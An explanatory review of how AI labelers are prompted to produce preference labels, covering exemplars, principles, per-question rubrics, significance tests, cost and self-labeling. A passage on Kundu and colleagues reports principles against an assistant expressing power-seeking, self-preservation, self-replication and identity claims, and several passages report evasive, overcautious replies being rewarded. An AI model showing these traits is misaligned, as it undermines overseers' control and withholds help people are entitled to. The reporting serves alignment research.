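On the items that allowed a comparison, accuracy was higher with a person's own examples (47.7% on harmlessness and 51.5% on helpfulness) than with other annotators' examples (45.0% and 47.1%). Other annotators' examples didn't raise accuracy above the score without examples, which matches what Lee and colleagues found for summaries and helpfulness. The harmlessness result also fits the idea that examples helped on harmlessness in their study because the question was confusing, since the annotators here simply stated a preference and other people's examples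 didn't help.

Including reasoning in the examples helped here, unlike in Lee and colleagues' test. The annotators had watched replays of their own sessions and explained their choices aloud. Adding these explanations raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. The explanations described what a particular person cared about, whereas Lee and colleagues' rationales mostly showed how to fill in a form. With eight such examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9.9 points higher on harmlessness and 5.8 higher on helpfulness than it did with none. This was the best of many combinations, so the true gains are probably smaller. The method's average accuracy was not reliably better than always predicting each person's most common answer, and collecting an explanation took about five times as long as recording how the annotator used the interface.

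Examples can also come from the same prompt as the response being judged. In a test of how AI agents handle private information, *PrivacyAlign* (2026) gave frontier models human annotations of responses to that prompt. The more annotations the models saw, the better they matched the researchers' carefully checked labels, and every pair of models agreed more often. In the fullest version, the annotations included people's comments on the response being judged, so the model had partly been told the answer. The method could still save work when a developer has to judge many new responses to a few prompts, but a preference dataset with tens of thousands of different prompts would need human annotations for each prompt.

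## How much does the wording of instructions and principles matter?

Besides examples, a developer can change the instructions, which takes almost no effort. Lee and colleagues compared a short and a long preamble on each task. For summaries, the short one doesn't define "better", while the long one defines four qualities. A coherent summary is easy to understand on its own, which matters more than perfect grammar. An accurate summary adds no information that isn't in the post and doesn't mix people up. A summary with good coverage includes the main information and keeps the post's purpose, such as asking for advice. Overall quality includes these three and anything else the labeler considers important.

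The table shows how many points of label agreement the long preamble added or cost, depending on what else was in the prompt.

| Rest of the prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | +1.3 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| One exemplar | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Two exemplars | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chain-of-thought, no exemplars | +0.5 | −1.3 | −0.5 |

The long preamble helped consistently only on summaries, where it added about 0.7 points on average. On the other two tasks the changes nearly cancel out, and the best prompt for each used the short preamble. Most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. The four rows also use the same pairs, so the four gains on summaries are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be.

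Lee and colleagues suggest that summaries benefited because judging them is a more complex task. Another possibility is that the short preambles were not equally vague. The helpfulness preamble already specifies the most "helpful and honest" response, and the harmlessness preamble specifies the most harmful. Only the summary preamble left the standard open, so definitions could add more there. Testing a summary preamble that names the four qualities without defining them would help separate the two explanations.

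### Principles decide which values count

A definition of coherence helps a labeler judge something that annotators probably cared about anyway. A principle can have a larger effect because it determines which values the labeler applies. Under "choose the less harmful response", a labeler should pick the safer reply even if most users would prefer the more useful one.

Anthropic's 2022 method drew one of 16 harmlessness principles at random for each label. Many of the principles overlap, but they don't always favor the same response. One favors the more family-friendly reply, another disfavors replies that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive", and a third favors what a wise and peaceful person like Gandhi might say. If a user wants revenge on a noisy neighbor, the labeling model might choose a stern lecture under one principle and a harmless prank under another.

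Drawing principles at random puts this disagreement into the dataset. Over many similar pairs, the average label is

$$\bar P(A) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} P_k(A)$$

where P_k(A) is the label under principle k. Suppose that 12 principles give the lecture 0.8 and the other four give it 0.3. The average is 0.675. The usual training loss is linear in the label, so a reward model that sees many such pairs learns roughly this average, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.7 in favor of the lecture. With a single principle, it would have learned a gap of 1.4 in favor or 0.8 against, depending on the principle. Mixing limits the damage from one badly worded principle, but it also dilutes a good one.

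Anthropic's researchers reported that mixing principles made the reward model notably more robust than using one principle for every label, but they gave no figures. In another stage of the method, where a model revised its own harmful responses, they found that using more principles did not improve the revisions' harmlessness scores. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, suggest that averaging over every principle for each pair might give better labels. They did not try it because of the computation required, which for 16 principles would mean 16 times as many calls to the labeler.

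### One general principle or many specific ones?

Kundu and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested whether the idea "do what's best for humanity" could replace a list of specific principles. They wanted to discourage an assistant from expressing five traits: a desire for power, a desire for self-preservation, a desire for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on its own identity. The specific list had four principles for each trait, while the general version had nine phrasings of the one idea, such as which response is less risky for humanity in the long run.

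In the cleanest comparison, only the principles changed, while the questions, responses and labeler stayed the same. The labeler, a 175B pretrained model prompted with a few worked examples, produced soft labels. Kundu and colleagues trained a 175B reward model on each set of labels and counted how often it scored a harmless answer above a risky one, using nine test sets of about 1,000 questions each.

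The specific principles did slightly better overall, although the general ones nearly matched them on some traits. The general principles did worst on self-identity, where the reward model preferred the harmless answer just under 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity. A labeler can infer that an AI seeking power might endanger people, but it is much less obvious who is harmed when an AI claims a right to define itself, so a developer who wants to discourage such claims has to include a principle that says so.

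The general principles did better on ordinary harmlessness. One test used 500 pairs of replies where four crowdworkers had all agreed which was more harmless. Reward models trained with the general principles matched these verdicts more often than the best one trained with the specific principles, even when both learned from the same questions and responses. Another general-principles model, trained on 97,706 broader questions, also beat a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each set of principles did well on the kind of judgment it described, so neither was better overall.

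The general principles are less general than the slogan suggests. Several contrast humanity's good with the AI's own interests, and another mentions existential risk, so they give the labeler strong hints about the five traits. They also don't define what is good for humanity. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem, because the labeler's answer depends on its training data and probably varies by culture and language.

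They also report that the general principles seemed to work only with a 175B-parameter reward model, which performed much better than the 52B one. But the labeler had 175B parameters throughout, so the result doesn't show how large a labeler must be to apply a general principle.

The responses being compared also mattered. In the experiments with specific principles, pairs written by a 6.4B model produced a better reward model than pairs written by a 175B model, probably because the smaller model's responses were more varied. A reward model learns very little about a principle from two responses that hardly differ on it.

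### A rubric for each request

Preambles and principles usually apply to a whole dataset, but a rubric can be written for a single question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question, based on a reference answer. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The essential criteria are using the right formula and recommending about 150 mEq, and showing the steps of the calculation is less important. A labeler that doesn't know the right dose can still check a response against these criteria.

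The labeler can check each criterion separately, in which case the response's score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Alternatively, the labeler can read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating gave the best results overall when Gunjal and colleagues used the scores to train policies.

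One test of the labelers paired practitioner-approved answers to health questions with deliberately worsened copies. Labelers of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had the rubric, and the smaller ones gained most. Rubrics written without a reference answer helped less. This is a narrow test of agreement with people, because nobody chose between two ordinary answers. The labelers only had to notice what had been made worse, which is easier with a list of what a good answer contains.

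Their training experiments give some idea of why rubrics help. They trained policies with different information in the labeler's prompt and scored the policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

| What the labeler saw besides the conversation | Policy's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
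| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone helped about as much as a rubric written without a reference, so part of the benefit of the best rubrics probably comes from the knowledge in the reference. HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, which favors policies that learned from rubrics. In the main experiments, a fixed list of generic criteria, such as conciseness and correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each question. The long preambles that Lee and colleagues used were also generic, which may be one reason they helped so little.

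A rubric helps a small labeler only if the labeler can apply it. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports how accurately Qwen3 models judge single criteria when the verdict comes from token probabilities. Accuracy was 58% for the 0.6B model, 77% for 1.7B, 89% for 4B and 91% for 8B, so the smallest model was not much better than guessing even when given the criterion. GPT-4o's verdicts served as the correct answers, and a human audit of 100 responses agreed with about 91% of them. Most of the disagreement was on softer criteria such as completeness and clarity.

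### Can the labeler write its own rubric?

Writing rubrics by hand for tens of thousands of requests would cancel much of the savings from AI labeling, so many systems have a model write them. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a simple version. The labeler reads only the request, outlines what a strong answer needs and how answers are likely to fail, and writes four to seven questions that it can check independently. It sees the two responses only after writing the questions, so it can't tailor the rubric to the one it prefers.

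*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared model-generated rubrics with human-written ones on 1,147 pairs that have human preference labels. Annotators wrote each human rubric from the request alone, as 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions. Without rubrics, labelers and reward models mostly matched 40–47% of the human preferences. Methods that generated their own rubrics matched about 58%, and human rubrics raised agreement by another 27 points.

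The starting point is low because of how the pairs were chosen. The benchmark favors pairs in which the worse response is much longer, better formatted or more confident, so a labeler that prefers polished responses will score below 50%. It also includes pairs on which AI judges had reasoned badly. Rubrics would probably help less on ordinary pairs. The gap between human-written and model-written rubrics is more informative, because both were tested on the same pairs.

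Zhang and colleagues found that models were good at checking explicit instructions but poor at working out unstated ones. For example, a walking tour for elderly people should include rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the request doesn't mention them. A labeler can easily check a response for rest breaks, but it first has to identify them as a requirement. Extra computation did not close the gap, because model-written rubrics soon stopped improving.

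Labelers also do better with yes-or-no questions than with fine distinctions. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), a 72B Qwen2.5 model graded students' answers to science questions with 76% accuracy when there were two categories and 57% when there were five. Some drop is expected because more categories mean more ways to be wrong, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell from 0.51 to 0.34.

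Labelers can differ in how strictly they apply even a detailed rubric. Deng and colleagues' labeler was more lenient than the human graders and often gave irrelevant answers partial credit. The labelers in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* were stricter than the experts. When the experts failed a response on a criterion, the labelers agreed 89–98% of the time, but they also failed responses that the experts had passed. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used the same rubric method to train a 4B policy with each of five labelers, and the policies' scores varied substantially. Simply averaging the labelers' scores did no better than using the best labeler alone.

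### Clearer instructions can produce the wrong kind of agreement

If labelers disagree about a criterion, a natural remedy is to rewrite it more clearly. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five current labelers, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the clauses in each rubric that the labelers disagreed on most. They gave it examples of the disagreements and the labelers' reasons, but no human labels. As a control, they had it rewrite an equal number of other clauses.

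On news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses made the labelers agree with each other more. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose by 0.069 from about 0.58. The labelers' correlation with the experts' ratings did not detectably change (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). Rewriting the other clauses had little effect on agreement among the labelers but left them slightly closer to the experts than rewriting the disputed ones did. That difference is about as large as chance could produce.

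A disputed clause usually has at least two reasonable readings. The rewrite can get every labeler to use the same reading, but without human labels the editing model can't determine which one the experts used. The experts worked from the original guidelines, so a rewrite could even make the labelers agree less with the experts.

Wording made a larger difference on HealthBench, where the labelers judged whether medical responses met a criterion. Agreement with physicians, measured by an average F1 score, ranged from 0.619 to 0.689 across six versions of the instructions. Most of this range came from HealthBench's own grading prompt, which scored 0.062 below the plain guidelines even though it requests an explanation before the verdict. The best version was a single rewrite by Claude Opus 5.5, but its advantage over the plain guidelines was too small to distinguish from chance.

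Han and Kim also summarize earlier work on editing rubrics. Adding concrete examples and context tended to improve agreement with people, while making rubrics more complex or having a language model elaborate the criteria tended to reduce it, so longer instructions don't reliably improve agreement.

### A more accurate labeler or a different target?

New wording can change label agreement in two ways. It can help the labeler apply the same standard more accurately, or it can give the labeler a different standard. Let s be the share of pairs on which the labeler's principle and the annotators' instructions favor the same response, and let a be the share on which the labeler applies its principle correctly. If the two are independent and the annotators make no mistakes, label agreement is

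$$as + (1-a)(1-s)$$

Suppose a labeler applies an old principle correctly on 85% of pairs, and the principle matches the annotators' instructions on 90%. Its label agreement is 78%. The developer switches to a clearer principle, which the labeler applies correctly on 95% of pairs but which matches the old instructions on only 75%. Label agreement falls to 72.5%, although the labeler now does what the developer wants 10 percentage points more often.

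The crowdworkers who labeled Anthropic's harmlessness data, which Lee and colleagues used, judged only which response was more harmful. A reply such as "I can't answer that" harms nobody, and Anthropic's researchers later concluded that the instructions had probably favored evasive replies. For later evaluations, they told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were harmless. A labeler that followed the newer standard perfectly would disagree with the old labels wherever crowdworkers had preferred an evasive reply to a thoughtful, equally harmless one.

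This choice of standard affected the results when Kundu and colleagues evaluated their policies. One policy, trained with the general principles and no data on helpfulness, became evasive. It looked like the most harmless of three policies on a score that measured only harm, but it fell behind in later comparisons by crowdworkers who were told to penalize evasion.

The best way to separate the two effects is to test each wording against labels collected under each standard. If a new wording improves agreement with both sets, the labeler has probably become more accurate. If it improves agreement with one and worsens it with the other, as happened with the general and specific principles, the target has probably changed. A test that needs fewer new labels is to have people apply the new principle to only the pairs whose verdict changes with the new wording. If the verdict changes on 10% of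 3,500 pairs, they relabel 350.

A change of wording may also make little difference. When Alloula and colleagues gave safety judges new definitions, the judges changed far fewer verdicts than the definitions required, so a steady score can mean that the new text had little effect on the labeler.

A developer who wants to reproduce existing human labels can fit the rubric to them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them, and rewards both when the verdict matches the given preference label. The developer then doesn't have to guess what the annotators valued, but if the annotators favored evasive replies, the rubrics will probably reward them too.

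## How soon does prompt engineering stop paying?

With a capable labeler, prompt engineering soon stops helping much. Lee and colleagues tried up to eleven prompts per task with PaLM 2 Large, and agreement was higher with the best prompt than with the plainest by 1.9 points on summaries, 1.3 on helpfulness and 2.7 on harmlessness. (Their text gives the harmlessness gain as 1.7, but the scores in their table are 69.4% and 72.1%.) Replacing the Extra-Small labeler with the Large one raised agreement on summaries by 15.3 points, about eight times the gain from the best prompt.

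The contrast is weaker for a developer who already has a decent labeler, because moving from Small to Large added only 4.2 points. Lee and colleagues also seem to have given all three sizes the prompt that suited the Large model best. Extra-Small might have done better with a simpler prompt, which would narrow the gap.

A bad prompt can lower label quality more than a good one raises it. On summaries, the prompt with eight exemplars scored 6.3 points below the plainest one. Much of the value of testing prompts may therefore come from catching bad ones.

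### Gains that do not add up

If a detailed preamble and chain-of-thought reasoning corrected different mistakes, the gain from using both would equal the sum of their separate gains. The table compares that sum with the gain Lee and colleagues measured from using both, in points over the plainest prompt.

| Task | Detail alone | Reasoning alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | +1.3 | +1.4 | +2.7 | +1.9 |
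| Helpfulness | −0.2 | +1.3 | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Harmlessness | +0.7 | +1.2 | +1.9 | +0.7 |

The combination fell short by about one point on every task. Chance could explain any one of these shortfalls, but three in the same direction suggest that the techniques overlap. The most striking case is harmlessness, where detail, reasoning and two exemplars each helped when added alone, but the prompt with all three scored slightly below the plainest prompt.

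Newer models show the same pattern. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 rate four responses to each question in RewardBench 2, where one response is the right choice. Showing the labeler an already scored example added one or two points to its accuracy. Once they averaged eight ratings per response, the example made almost no difference, probably because both techniques make the labeler use the scale more consistently. A set-up combining everything they had tried scored 82.6%, one point below a simpler and cheaper one.

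### Can a two-point gain be told from chance?

A labeler that agrees with people on 76% of 3,500 pairs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{3500}} \approx 0.7 \text{ points}$$

If two prompts had been tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 1.0 point. A gain of 1.9 points would then be borderline significant, and a gain of 1.3 could easily be luck.

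Lee and colleagues tested their prompts on the same pairs, which is more precise. A sample that happens to contain many easy pairs raises both scores and leaves the difference alone. Only the pairs on which the two prompts give different labels matter. If those make up a share c of n pairs, and the gain is g, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c-g^2}{n}}$$

With 3,500 pairs, the standard error is 0.5 points if the prompts disagree on 10% of pairs and 0.8 if they disagree on 20%. The 1.9-point gain is then about 2.5 to 3.5 standard errors, so it probably isn't pure luck. Lee and colleagues do not report how many labels changed.

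Lail and Markham's results show how much the pairing helps. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the ranges overlap. But when they repeatedly resampled the questions and compared both prompts on each resample, the longer prompt scored higher more than 99.9% of the time.

The share of labels that a prompt edit changes can be much larger than the gain in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a second prompt for the same task changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The sample is tiny, and the second prompt added step-by-step instructions as well as rewording the first. Still, a large number of changed labels doesn't show that an edit improved them.

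Lee and colleagues also picked the best of ten or eleven prompts and reported its score on the same pairs, which tends to inflate the score. Suppose that ten alternatives were all exactly as good as the plainest prompt. The highest-scoring one would still beat it by chance, by about 0.6 points on average if any two prompts disagreed on 10% of pairs, or 0.8 points if they disagreed on 20%. The inflation is smaller when one prompt really is better, but it could account for a good part of the 1.3-point gain on helpfulness. Chance also makes it unclear which prompt is best. On summaries, three others scored within 0.6 points of the top one.

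The remedy is to choose on one set of pairs and measure on another. Lail and Markham did this with a formula for blending the ratings of a small and a large labeler. The formula scored 83.2% on the data they used to tune it. On held-out questions it scored 80.2%, below the 81.5% that the large labeler reached by averaging its own ratings.

Larger searches need more care because luck can inflate the best score. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, compared 4,480 combinations of model, prompt and settings, first testing each on only 400 human-labeled comparisons. If all 4,480 were equally good and their errors were independent, the luckiest would score about nine points too high on a test that small. The researchers therefore kept the top 1,200 for a longer test and the top 400 of those for a third, then measured the final choices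 on 3,000 fresh comparisons.

### What a point of accuracy costs

Jayarao and colleagues measured both accuracy and computation for each technique. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over the four RewardBench categories. The last column shows the extra computation per point of accuracy gained.

| Added to the plain prompt | Points gained | Total computation | Extra computation per point |
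|---|---|---|---|
| A rubric for the category | 4.9 | 1.3× | 6% |
| A reference answer | 6.2 | 1.4× | 7% |
| Reasoning mode | 10.5 | 1.8× | 8% |
| Three exemplars | 3.1 | 3.7× | 88% |
| Seven exemplars | 4.5 | 8.2× | 158% |
| Repeated judging | 0.9 | 3.0× | over 200% |

Exemplars take a lot of computation because each contains a request and two full responses, which the labeler must process again for every new pair. The first three exemplars added 3.1 points, and the next four added only 1.4 while more than doubling the computation. A system that stores the processed exemplars can avoid much of this repetition, so the figures overstate the computation needed for a large batch that uses one fixed prompt.

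The computation figures understate the resources needed for rubrics and reference answers. They leave out the work Jayarao and colleagues did to prepare separate rubrics for each part of the benchmark, and the use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the reference answers.

Reasoning mode also compared well with using a larger model. The 1.7B model with reasoning was nearly as accurate as the 4B model without it. It probably used about a quarter less computation in total, because computation per token grows roughly with the number of parameters.

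PaLM 2's explanations were short, so reasoning added little to the cost. Lee and colleagues based their cost estimate on 830 tokens of prompt and 61 tokens of explanation in each of the two orders. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, reading the prompt twice cost about five cents and writing the two explanations cost less than one cent. They counted one call per order, although the method makes two, and paying for both in full would bring the total to about 11 cents. Running both orders doubled the cost, while adding eight exemplars would have made the prompt nearly five times as long.

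Lail and Markham measured the costs of prompting, repeated rating and model choice on the same scale. They turned reasoning off and set the cost of rating each response once with GPT-5.4 to 1.

| Labeler and method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one rating | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one rating, added criterion | 74.7% | about 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, eight ratings | 71.4% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight ratings | 79.2% | 1.2 |
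| GPT-5.4 mini, eight ratings, added criterion | 81.5% | about 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4, eight ratings | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, eight ratings, added criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |

The criterion is a single sentence that depends on the type of question. For maths, it tells the labeler to focus on whether the reasoning is valid and the final answer is accurate. The original prompt asked about general qualities such as creativity and detail, so it makes sense that maths gained most, at 12 points. Lail and Markham fixed the sentences before collecting any data, so they could not have picked the wording that happened to score best. But the sentence has to match the type of question, so a developer with mixed data would have to sort the requests first.

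Averaging eight ratings helped more, although much of the gain may come from breaking ties. A tie for first place counted as a mistake, and averaging cut ties from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. If half of the questions that stopped being ties were resolved correctly by chance, that would account for 8 of the 9.8 points gained. A labeler that compares two responses directly and gives a soft label rarely ties, so averaging would help it less.

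### Varying the model and the prompt together

Salinas and colleagues' search is the most direct evidence that tuning a prompt may add little. They tested 80 prompts in combination with seven open models of 7B to 72B parameters, four temperatures, and judging the responses in one order or both, then counted which choices were most common among the 100 best labelers. The choice of model mattered most, and the answer format mattered almost as much. Scoring both responses from 0 to 10 worked better than naming a winner or rating five separate criteria. Asking for an explanation made the labels worse, and including an example in the prompt helped the larger models but hurt the smaller ones. Good prompts also tended to work across models of similar size.

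The tuned labelers did no better than ordinary ones, although the results above suggest that the prompt matters a lot. On votes from Chatbot Arena, where guessing scores 33% because ties are allowed, the best small, medium and large labelers from the search agreed with people 45%, 47% and 49% of the time. In an earlier part of the same paper, Qwen2.5 models of 7B, 32B and 72B with one default prompt scored 45%, 48% and 50% on another sample of the votes. Salinas and colleagues do not make this comparison, and it isn't a clean test because their search also favored cheap labelers. The most likely explanation is that most of the variation came from poor prompts and the default was already good.

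The search found cheap labelers, at $0.21 to $0.48 per thousand labels. They also did well on a second dataset, where the medium one agreed with people 78% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4. But there are no scores for the same models with a default prompt, so we can't tell how much of that success came from the prompt.

Recent reasoning models differ less from one another, and the prompt matters even less. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with three levels of prompt detail. The labelers received 600 difficult questions with the correct answers and judged whether another model's answers were right. Changing only the prompt moved accuracy by 0.4 points on average, and changing only the model moved it by 1.2. Average accuracy was already 96.5%, which left little room for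 either to make a difference. For most answers, the verdict counted as correct was the labelers' own consensus.

On the 47 questions on which the labelers disagreed, changing the model shifted accuracy by 12.7 points. Changing the prompt shifted it by 2.1 points, although it changed 17.5% of the verdicts. Detailed prompts also changed the kind of error. Wrong answers that the labeler accepted made up 81% of errors with the plainest prompt and 52% with the most detailed one. Two prompts with the same accuracy can therefore train a policy differently.

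Tuning a prompt for each model family doesn't remove the differences between models either. *LitBench* (2025), a test of preferences in creative writing, did this, and accuracy still ranged from 58% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Within the GPT-4.1 family, the full model scored 70% and the mini version 63%.

### Do automatically optimized prompts last?

A developer can also have a program rewrite the prompt. In GEPA, a typical method, a language model reads the labeler's mistakes and proposes new prompts. The program tests them and keeps those that do best on different groups of examples. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA and four other methods on labelers that rated shopping-assistant conversations for bias, toxicity and personalization.

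The labelers labeled 500 conversation turns, and the program updated the prompt up to six times, using the human ratings collected so far. After turn 214, the mix of high and low ratings changed abruptly. The table shows how much the optimized prompts reduced the average rating error, compared with a fixed prompt, in runs that began with low-rated conversations.

| Labeler and method | Before the change | Just after it | At the end |
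|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, rewritten rubric | 54.3% | −8.4% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GEPA and chosen exemplars | 50.6% | 20.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4, rewritten rubric | 52.4% | 0.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemma 4, chosen exemplars | 39.7% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

These gains are far larger than any Lee and colleagues found, but some did not carry over to different data. The rewritten rubrics halved the error, but the entire benefit disappeared when the data changed, plausibly because the rubrics had partly tuned the labeler toward low ratings. A labeler that picks the better of two responses has no typical rating to learn, so optimization probably improves it less and a change in the data probably hurts it less.

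The best method also depended on the labeler. Of 23 configurations, only two gave an efficient balance of error and token use for both models. Using more tokens didn't reliably reduce error. With Gemma 4, one method reached its lowest error with about 18.7 million tokens, and a larger version used 26.3 million without improving on it. However, a developer runs the optimization only once. Spread over the 92,000 pairs in the OpenAI summary dataset, 18.7 million tokens would come to about 200 per pair, far fewer than a single exemplar would add to each prompt.

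*Beyond the Answer* (2026) gives a similar warning about changing models, although it tested problem-solving rather than labeling. GEPA raised DeepSeek-V3.2's algebra score from 86% with a simple handwritten prompt to 100%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, a handwritten prompt that asked for reasoning beat the optimized one in both algebra and science. Judging by the scores, each test appears to have had only 36 questions, so small differences mean little.

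### Where a better prompt still pays

A prompt can still improve accuracy as much as a larger model does when the labeler is small and the standard is specific. In Jayarao and colleagues' test, a written rubric raised the 1.7B model's accuracy on safety from 71.6% to 84.5%, about the same as the 4B model's accuracy without a rubric. But a labeler can be too small to benefit. The same rubric lowered the 0.6B model's accuracy from 47.8% to 44.0%.

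Better prompts can still improve strong labelers when the rating standard is ambiguous. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models rate the toxicity of sentences from 1 to 7, changing the prompt moved the average error by 0.12 points, while changing the model moved it by only 0.07. The prompt mattered more by this measure, although Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the model the dominant source of variation across their tasks. Much of the benefit came from explaining a scale that ran from −3 to 3, which the models had misread when the prompt gave no guidance.

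Some preferences are hard to put into any prompt. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared written criteria with models trained directly on real choices, such as which papers a conference accepted and which stories readers upvoted. They estimate that written criteria can capture at least 85% of the shared preference in fields such as coding and journalism, but only 61–85% in creative writing and peer review. These figures overstate what prompting alone can achieve, because a trained model decided how much weight each criterion should get.

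A developer needs few human-labeled pairs to find out whether better prompting would produce a large gain on a task. The table shows roughly how many pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the usual 5% significance level, when both prompts are tested on the same pairs.

| True gain | Prompts disagree on 10% of pairs | Prompts disagree on 20% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 300 | 600 |
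| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 |

A few hundred pairs are enough to try several very different prompts and find one that is five points better, with a fresh set to confirm it. Gaining the last point would take 7,800 pairs, which would cost about $5,200 at Lee and colleagues' estimate of $0.67 per human label. At their estimated price for GPT-4, the same amount would pay for labeling all 92,000 summary pairs.

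## Can a labeler no larger than the policy still improve it?

In the main experiments of Lee and colleagues, the labeler was much larger than the policy, so the policy may have improved only because it learned from a better model's labels. To check this, they repeated the summarization experiment with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeler, the same size as the policy. Human evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the SFT baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with labels from the Large model.

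The difference between these win rates had a p-value of 0.07, so Lee and colleagues do not count it as significant, but the two labelers may still differ in usefulness. A 3-point difference with that p-value implies a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the Large labeler's true advantage could be anything from zero to about six points. Still, a 68% win rate is far above 50%, so a labeler can be useful without being larger than the policy.

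Lee and colleagues also tried direct RLAIF, which trains the policy without a reward model. The labeler instead rates each response from 1 to 10 as soon as the policy has written it. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeler gives each one and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The table compares the three summarization policies.

| Labeler and method | Win rate against the SFT baseline | Corrected for length |
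|---|---|---|
| Large, with a reward model | 71% | 59% |
| Extra-Small, with a reward model | 68% | 59% |
| Extra-Small, direct scores | 74% | 65% |

The last column matters because the trained policies wrote longer summaries, and people tend to prefer those. Summaries from the policy trained with the Large labeler averaged 164 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, and used it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length. The correction is rough, but it removes the Large labeler's lead and leaves direct scoring ahead. Evaluators who compared the two Extra-Small policies preferred the one trained on direct scores 60% of the time, or 56% after the correction.

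On helpfulness, direct scoring reached a win rate of 66%, compared with 63% for the Large labeler with a reward model. Here the labeler and the starting policy had identical weights, so the model improved using only its own ratings. The summarization test was less strict because its labeler was an instruction-tuned model, while the policy started from a version fine-tuned on Reddit summaries.

Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons why direct scores worked better. A reward model is an imperfect copy of the labeler, and it becomes stale as the policy starts to write responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Position bias may be a third reason. When Extra-Small compared two summaries, it often chose based on their order, which it cannot do when it rates one summary at a time.

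Direct scoring takes more labeling than the standard method, which used 92,000 pairs. The policy went through roughly 117,000 training posts eight times, so with one summary per post on each pass, the labeler would have rated over 900,000 summaries. Lee and colleagues used the small labeler here to save computation, so their results don't show whether a large one would have done better.

### A labeler only has to beat chance

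A model can learn from its own preference labels because the labeler only has to pick the better of two responses more often than chance. It doesn't have to write better responses than the policy does.

Suppose that the policy writes a good response on a share p of its attempts, and that the labeler compares two attempts at a time. When exactly one is good, the labeler picks it with probability a. The picked responses are then good more often than the policy's average response, by

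$$p(1-p)(2a-1)$$

The gain is positive for any labeler that is right more than half the time. If p is 30% and the labeler is right 66% of the time, as estimated earlier for Extra-Small on summaries, 37% of the responses it picks are good. If it is right 86% of the time, like PaLM 2 Large, 45% are good. Training moves the policy towards the picked responses, so the weaker labeler still improves the policy, but more slowly.

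A labeler cannot improve a policy that never writes a good response, no matter how accurate the labeler is. In an extreme case from *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters learned to accurately recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The model could not write a single correct route, so choosing among its own attempts would have taught it nothing.

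### Random errors average out

A reward model learns from patterns across many pairs, so it can be more accurate than the labels it learns from. Suppose that summaries that include the poster's question are better in a share ½ + δ of pairs. A labeler that is right with probability a, and makes its mistakes at random, picks those summaries in a share

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (2a-1)\,\delta$$

The mistakes weaken the pattern but do not reverse it. The share of n labels varies randomly by about 1/(2√n) for any labeler, so the number of labels needed to see the pattern equally clearly is proportional to 1/(2a − 1)².

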